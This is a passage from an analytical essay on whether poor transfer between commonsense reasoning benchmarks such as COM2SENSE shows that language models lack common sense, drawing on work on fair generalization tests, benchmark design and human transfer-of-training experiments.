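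Both results can be true because they concern different causes of improvement. Larger models and more pretraining raise scores on all three benchmarks together, while fine-tuning on one teaches a model things useful mainly for that benchmark. Similarly, older children have larger vocabularies and run faster than younger ones, so vocabulary and running speed correlate, but teaching a child new words won't make them run faster.

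Training experiments are better for finding out whether learning one thing improves another, because the researcher changes only the training. But a failure to transfer may come from the training method, as Huan and colleagues' results with mathematics training suggest. Comparing finished models doesn't depend on one fine-tuning method and can cover dozens of abilities at once. It can also show that two supposedly different tests rank models in nearly the same order, which a failed transfer between them would not reveal.

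Correlations can miss a connection as well as exaggerate one. If every model gets nearly all the questions right on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the test won't correlate with other tests. Training a weaker model might still reveal transfer.

Because COM2SENSE labels both domain and scenario, it would allow a more careful comparison across models. If causal and comparative reasoning are separate skills that apply across domains, models' physical comparative scores should correlate more strongly with their social comparative scores than with their social causal scores. Model size and question format should affect both correlations about equally, so the difference between them would be informative even if both were high. Since the comparison needs no training data, all the publicly labelled pairs could serve as test questions if the models hadn't seen them in pretraining.

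## How much transfer should be expected

A drop in accuracy counts against a model only if a competent model would have dropped less. Kejriwal and Shen, and Branco and colleagues, expected a model with common sense to lose little accuracy between benchmarks, but there are good reasons to expect a larger loss. People have common sense if anything does, so experiments on them are a useful check. In those experiments, transfer was complete in some conditions and close to zero in others.

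### The argument from failed transfer

Spelled out, the case against a model that fails to transfer runs as follows:

1. The training category and the test category need the same skill.
2. The training data are enough to teach that skill.
3. Nothing else that affects accuracy differs between the categories.
4. So a model that does much worse after training on the other category has not learned the skill.

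Any one of the three premises can be false while the other two are true. Suppose a child who has practised addition does badly on a new worksheet. The worksheet may contain subtraction, which needs a different skill. The child may have practised only sums that add 2, which is too little to learn addition from. Or the worksheet may be in a language the child can't read. All three explanations have to be false before the result suggests that the child can't add.

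Even then, the conclusion assumes that a learner who has a skill will use it whenever it applies, which people often fail to do.

### Two opposite readings of one result

Branco and colleagues reasoned that if models learn commonsense knowledge and reasoning, they should be able to apply them to similar tasks without further training. Kejriwal and Shen pointed out that all five benchmarks they used were meant to test commonsense reasoning. Both teams assume that the tasks require a shared skill, so they treat poor transfer as evidence of a flaw in the model or the data it learned from.

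Singh and colleagues considered the knowledge domains in COM2SENSE intuitively distinct and wanted to know whether its two scenarios, causal and comparative, were also distinct or shared a skill. They took the poor transfer between the scenarios as a sign that they were distinct, "underscoring the significance of having reasoning types". This inference holds only if the model learned causal reasoning from the causal statements. The model did only moderately better than guessing even on new causal statements, so it may have had little causal reasoning to transfer.

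A small calculation shows why the two readings can't both rest on the failure alone. Write $S$ for the claim that the two categories need the same skill, and $L$ for the claim that the model learned the skill its training category needs. In the simplest case, transfer succeeds if both claims are true and fails otherwise. Suppose someone gives the claims probabilities $s$ and $l$ before the experiment and treats them as independent. After a failure, the probabilities should be

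$$P(S \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{s(1-l)}{1-sl} \qquad P(L \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{l(1-s)}{1-sl}$$

With some invented starting points, this gives:

| Same skill, before | Model learned it, before | Same skill, after | Model learned it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

When a model transfers poorly between categories, someone who was already nearly sure that the categories share a skill will conclude that the model didn't learn it, while someone who was nearly sure that the model learned its skill will conclude that the categories differ. Someone with no prior view should find both explanations more likely than before, but has no reason to prefer one. Choosing between them takes evidence from outside the transfer test about what the categories share.

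The COM2SENSE paper contains a little such evidence. Three people checked every pair of statements, partly for whether it fitted its assigned category, and their agreement was 0.989 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. People can therefore recognise the categories, but that doesn't show that the categories require different kinds of reasoning, since people can also tell questions about cats from questions about dogs.

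Models trained on the full mix of statements scored lower on causal statements than on comparative ones in the physical domain, but higher in the social and temporal domains. Singh and colleagues suggest that causal statements about social life and time are more common in the text that models learn from. If so, familiarity with the subject matter affects accuracy at least as much as the type of reasoning does, which is evidence against the view that each scenario tests a separate skill. This evidence is weak, though, because the physical causal statements may simply be harder.

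### One skill or a collection of them

The most direct objection to the first premise is that common sense may have no single core skill. Davis and Marcus (2015) don't quite claim this in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, but they describe very varied kinds of reasoning. They list four areas in which researchers had made substantial progress: categories, time, actions and their effects, and the direction in which quantities change. Each has its own methods. Given that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, a program can work out that he died first by solving simple inequalities. It can work out that Lassie is furry by passing that property down from mammals to dogs and from dogs to Lassie. A program could make either of these inferences perfectly without being able to make the other.

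They add that many commonsense facts are each rarely needed. For example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts mention this and the robot will seldom need to know it. If much of common sense consists of such facts, several thousand training questions will cover only a tiny share of them, and a new benchmark will mostly test others.

How much transfer to expect also depends on how general the underlying rule is. Anyone who sticks a pin into a carrot knows that the hole will be in the carrot. Davis and Marcus ask whether the rule behind this also covers driving nails into wood, pushing a finger through a knitted mitten, and putting a pin into water, where the hole fills at once. Learning about carrots should help with mittens if one rule covers every case, but not if each material needs its own. Davis and Marcus report that nobody had a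 general solution.

The survey predates large language models and was too pessimistic about what programs could do, since GPT-4 has scored 94% on COM2SENSE. But a model that knows many separate things could also get that score, so the result doesn't show what common sense consists of.

Kejriwal and Shen could reply that a person with common sense can answer both physical and social questions, whether or not the two need the same skill. A model with common sense should do the same, and one that fails on either lacks part of common sense. This seems right, but it changes what the experiment shows. If the two benchmarks need different skills, training on one would not help with the other, and the cross-category score only measures how well the model does on the second benchmark. The score can show that the model lacks common sense, but not what the model learned from the first benchmark or what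 that benchmark measures.

Both teams that assume a shared skill also allow for exceptions. Kejriwal and Shen note that some of their questions may not be about common sense as cognitive scientists understand it, and that others may need specialised or cultural knowledge. One example they give is a HellaSwag question about shuffleboard. Branco and colleagues found that training on ARCT, the benchmark of arguments and their hidden assumptions, helped least with the other tasks. They call this somewhat expected, because ARCT covers narrower subjects and requires identifying the assumption behind an argument instead of answering a question. But if task differences explain ARCT's weak transfer, they might also explain some of the other failures.

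### Whether the training data settle the rule

Even if two categories share a skill, the training data may be consistent with several rules, only one of which works in the new category. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test is fair only if the training data contain enough information to support the generalization it requires. Otherwise, a model may fail because of a gap in the data that no model could overcome.

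"Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference" calls a training set fair if an imaginary learner can solve the whole task after training on it. This learner solves a problem in steps, memorises the result of every step it has seen, and never guesses.

Their simplest example uses sentences of the form "if A then B". A is either true or false. B is also true or false, but has either "not" or a dummy word in front of it, and the dummy word changes nothing. This allows eight sentences, and four are enough for training:

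| Training sentence | What the learner works out first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then (dummy) false | If true, then false | False |
| If true, then not false | If true, then true | True |
| If false, then not true | If false, then false | True |
| If false, then (dummy) true | If false, then true | True |

These four sentences show "if" with every combination of true and false, and show "not" and the dummy word with both values. The learner can now solve "if true, then not true", which it has never seen, by turning "not true" into "false" and looking up the result. Without the third sentence it couldn't, because it would never have seen "not" in front of "true". A person could solve it without that sentence, but only if they already knew what "not" means.

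By this standard, withholding a whole type of reasoning from training is unfair. Geiger and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for doing this, including one that tested networks on De Morgan's laws (the rules for negating "and" and "or") after training them on data that never used these laws. The cross-scenario test has a similar design, since a model trained only on causal statements gets no labelled example of how to judge whether a mop is better than a broom.

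Networks can still fail a fair test, but those failures are easier to interpret. Geiger and colleagues built a fair test from artificial sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "no". Networks had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For example, if every tall kid happily kicks every rock, it follows that no tall kid does not kick some large rock. The training set had 500,000 examples, and the memorising learner solved the task perfectly. Four standard types of neural network scored between 47% and 54% on new examples, against 33% for guessing, although one got 98% of its training examples right. Two networks designed to compare the sentences phrase by phrase scored 80% and 90%. Since the data were sufficient, Geiger and colleagues could reasonably blame the design of the standard networks.

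The training data in that experiment also gave the correct relation between each pair of phrases inside the sentences, because the memorising learner needs the result of every step. Without this information, all the networks failed, including the two specialised ones. Commonsense benchmarks usually provide only the final answer, so by this definition they may be unfair even within a single category.

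The definition is hard to apply to common sense, though. It requires a list of the steps in a problem and every input each step can take, and nobody can write that list for a problem like whether to forgive a man who ran a red light. It also doesn't account for pretraining. The pretraining text for RoBERTa and DeBERTa contained many comparisons, so fine-tuning on causal statements didn't have to teach comparison from nothing. That makes the test fair, but any success may then come from pretraining instead of the training category.

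### Variety in the training data

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, consider Geiger and colleagues' definition of a fair task too strict. They argue that it is fair to ask a model to understand sentences whose structure is new to it, because people do this easily. Their example is a sentence whose subject is a long clause about a hedgehog that ate almost a whole cake and went to sleep in her burrow. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues formally define a property that is sufficient for fairness but then treat it as necessary, although a task without it might still be fair for some other reason.

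Their own experiments use COGS, a dataset in which a model translates English sentences into logical notation. During training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as the object of a sentence. The test uses them as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". A small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, got none of these right after the original training. Moisio and colleagues then added a different kind of phrase to the training data, such as "a man painting the spaceship":

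| Where the added phrases appeared in training | Accuracy on the withheld structure |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (original data) | 0.0% |
| Only in subjects | 0.2% |
| In subjects and objects | 32.0% |

The added phrases helped only when they appeared in both positions. Moisio and colleagues infer that the training data had to include different kinds of noun phrase in the same role before the model could treat them as interchangeable. The 32.0% average has a standard deviation of 17.6 points, so the benefit was unreliable. Still, some models learned to handle the withheld structure in the subject, even though it never appeared there in the training data.

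A model's failure to transfer after training on one category is therefore weak evidence about what it could learn from several. Training on every category except one would better test whether a model can learn a shared skill, because a rule that works only for causal statements would no longer fit the training data. Varied training does not guarantee transfer, however, since the language model trained on three theory-of-mind benchmarks did no better on the fourth.

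The amount of data matters too. When Singh and colleagues increased the training set from 20% to 40% of the COM2SENSE data, DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy rose from 41.5% to 48.0%. Increasing it to 60% added less than half a point, although T5 continued to improve. The models in the cross-scenario test had fewer training examples than any of these, so a shortage of data probably contributed to their weak results. The plateau suggests that more statements of the same kind would have helped DeBERTa only to a limited extent.

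A more general reply to Geiger and colleagues is that any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner has to prefer some of them to others. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) describes a case in which BERT preferred the wrong rule: after training on a standard dataset, it was likely to conclude from "the detective followed the suspect" that the suspect followed the detective. BERT could learn to use word order when the training set included more examples that depended on it, but it used easier patterns when those were enough. People would start by assuming that word order matters. On this view, incomplete data don't excuse a model's failure, because much of what researchers want from a model is a sensible choice among the rules that fit.

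### Everything else that changes

The third premise is the least plausible for existing benchmarks, which also differ in format, writers and source material. Kejriwal and Shen argue that their models weren't simply confused, because accuracy stayed well above what random answers would have produced, around 20% on CycIC and 50% on aNLI. This rules out total confusion, but a partly confused model could produce the same scores, especially since RoBERTa can answer many of the questions without any fine-tuning.

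Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that tests that differ from the training data guarantee poor scores for current models but obscure the abilities researchers want to measure. They object to adversarial data collection, in which people or programs select questions because a particular model gets them wrong. They point out that any model that makes mistakes would fail a test made up of its own errors, so a low score on such a test doesn't show what the model lacks.

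Cross-category tests don't select questions this way, so the complaint doesn't directly apply to them, but some of the benchmarks do. COM2SENSE excludes every pair in which neither statement fooled its RoBERTa model, and HellaSwag uses wrong endings that were filtered to fool BERT. Bowman and Dahl warn that such filtering can remove questions that need an important skill because the model has already mastered it. If RoBERTa was already good at some kinds of comparison, COM2SENSE lacks the statements that would have shown this, as well as some of the statements on which transfer was most likely to succeed.

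They do expect transfer under narrower conditions. They write that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of language. They define a task as a skill exercised in a specific input and output format. A drop in performance between two multiple-choice tests of social reasoning would therefore be a serious problem for one of them, but a drop from PIQA to Social IQA, or from multiple choice to true or false, would not, because the task has changed.

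Those who expect more transfer can answer that a skill tied to one format isn't what anyone means by common sense. People don't lose their knowledge of mops when a question changes from multiple choice to true or false. This is a fair criticism of a model that fails because the format changed, but failing for that reason is different from being unable to reason about mops. A few worked examples in the new format may fix the format problem, but they would do little for a model that can't reason about mops.

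### What people can do without the training

Linzen makes the strongest case for demanding more of models. He estimates that T5 learned from about 130 billion words, while a person hears or reads fewer than 100 million before adulthood. Yet people learn new language tasks quickly and generalize consistently to structures they have rarely or never met. He proposes that researchers stop fine-tuning on the benchmark they use for evaluation. A model would learn what the task is from a separate dataset, so every evaluation would test transfer. He also wants experts to write test questions that can't be solved with simple tricks. Bowman and Dahl are wary of using expert-written questions in general benchmarks, because experts tend to write about the phenomena they already study.

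People have also seen, lifted and spilled things. Linzen doubts that this experience could make up for such a large difference in the number of words, and suggests testing this by training models on images as well. His doubt seems reasonable for grammar but less convincing for common sense, since someone who has mopped a floor has learned about mops in a way that no amount of text can exactly reproduce.

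He concedes that comparing people with fine-tuned models is arguably unfair to the people. A model has usually seen many thousands of examples from the same source as the test, while a person relies on a general understanding of language. The model loses that advantage in a cross-category test, so its score there is fairer to compare with the human score than its in-category score is.

But some human scores come from people who have had practice. For COM2SENSE, Singh and colleagues recruited ten of the best workers who had helped write the statements. These workers had passed a qualification quiz about the dataset, though none had to judge statements they had written. The reported human accuracy of about 95% comes from majority votes among three of them, on 100 pairs. It is evidence that experienced people agree on the answers, but it doesn't measure how well someone would do with no practice,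 or after seeing only causal statements.

### Training people in one subject and testing them in another

Psychologists have run experiments closer to the cross-category test. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who practised estimating the areas of paper shapes improved much less on shapes of other sizes and forms than on those they had practised. They argued that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. Their result counted against the older theory of formal discipline, which held that studying abstract rules improves reasoning in everyday life.

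Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett argue in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that psychologists had rejected formal discipline on "rather scant evidence". They studied graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved the students' reasoning about statistics and about whether a study had confused two possible causes. Training in chemistry did not, presumably because chemists seldom have to deal with uncertain evidence about people. Graduate training helped only when the subject used the kind of reasoning being tested.

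Much of the related research concerns the law of large numbers, the rule that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave people brief lessons on the rule. Participants then used statistical reasoning more often and more effectively in everyday problems. The researchers argue that people already have an intuitive version of the rule that isn't tied to any subject, so teaching can improve how they use it across all subjects. Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987), in *Teaching reasoning*, contrast this with the prevailing view that people may have only separate rules for each subject, in which case training in one would not help with another.

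Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett tested the two views against each other in 1991, with an experiment that is close to a transfer matrix for people. They taught participants the law of large numbers through example problems about either sports or ability testing, then tested them on one subject or the other. For example, someone who had learned not to judge an athlete by a couple of games might have to decide how much to conclude from a single test score. Participants tested immediately after the lesson did as well in the new subject as in the one they had trained on. After two weeks, performance in the trained subject had held up. Performance in the other subject had declined but was still better than that of untrained people.

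Immediate retention was therefore about 100%, but this doesn't mean that most participants had mastered the rule. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accept that the improvement was statistically significant but note that most of the college students still didn't apply the training to the problems. If a lesson on sports raised the use of the rule from 20% to 40% of answers in both subjects (invented figures), retention would be complete, yet 60% of answers would still not use the rule. A high retention score should always be reported with the size of the gain.

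In 1992, Edward Smith, Christopher Langston and Nisbett turned this kind of result into a criterion. They proposed that one sign that people use an abstract rule is that training in another subject improves their performance as much as training in the subject being tested, provided that both use the same rule. For models, this corresponds to 100% retention. This standard is demanding and makes sense only when there is independent reason to think that the rule is the same.

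Transfer is much worse when the training is supposed to strengthen a broad ability. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined many earlier meta-analyses. Exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind, improved performance on other memory tasks. But they had no effect on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, after the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Training with music, chess and video games did no better.

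Training on one commonsense benchmark to improve common sense in general is more like these exercises than like a lesson on the law of large numbers. Given that comparison, RoBERTa models' small gains on other benchmarks are unsurprising, and people might gain no more from similar training.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

The students' lessons on sample size explained how the rule applied to each example, whereas a model fine-tuned on COM2SENSE is given only the correct answers and has to find the rule itself. The students' perfect immediate transfer is therefore probably too high a target for the model. The comparison would be closer if the training data included explanations, or worked solutions of the kind that large language models learn from.

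Fong and Nisbett also chose two subject areas to which the same rule applied, so their study meets the first premise. The scenarios in COM2SENSE do not meet it, because the rule differs between them.

The experiments on people were also scored differently. Researchers could read the participants' answers and see whether they had used statistical reasoning, so a lucky guess didn't count as evidence that someone had applied the rule. A model scored on accuracy gets the same credit for a correct answer whether it guessed, took a shortcut or reasoned soundly. The experiments on people also had untrained control groups, while Kejriwal and Shen's study had none.

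Training can also damage a model in ways that have no obvious human parallel. Models fine-tuned on CycIC did worse on PIQA than RoBERTa did with no fine-tuning, whereas a lesson about sports is unlikely to make anyone worse at judging test scores. Models forget when they train on something else, but a saved model will give the same answers two weeks later, so the decline that Fong and Nisbett measured has no direct equivalent.

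### Why a shared skill can still leave a large loss

In-category training usually teaches more than a skill. Suppose that the gain over guessing has three parts: $r$ from reasoning that both categories need, $f$ from facts about the test category, and $d$ from patterns specific to the dataset. If training on the other category teaches all of the shared reasoning and nothing else of use, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{r}{r+f+d}$$

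An in-category accuracy of 80% on two-answer questions is a gain of 30 points over chance. Suppose 15 of those points come from reasoning, 9 from facts and 6 from dataset patterns. If all of the reasoning transfers but the facts and patterns don't, retention is only 50%. Removing the dataset patterns would raise retention only to 15/24, or about 63%. The remaining loss would reflect useful facts that training on the other category would not be expected to teach. Real gains won't divide this neatly, since a fact is often useless without the reasoning that applies it.

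This also helps explain why people could reach 100% on the law of large numbers. They presumably already knew enough about sports and tests, so the lesson only had to add the rule. A large language model has similarly learned most everyday facts before any fine-tuning, so its retention should be higher than RoBERTa's if two categories share a skill.
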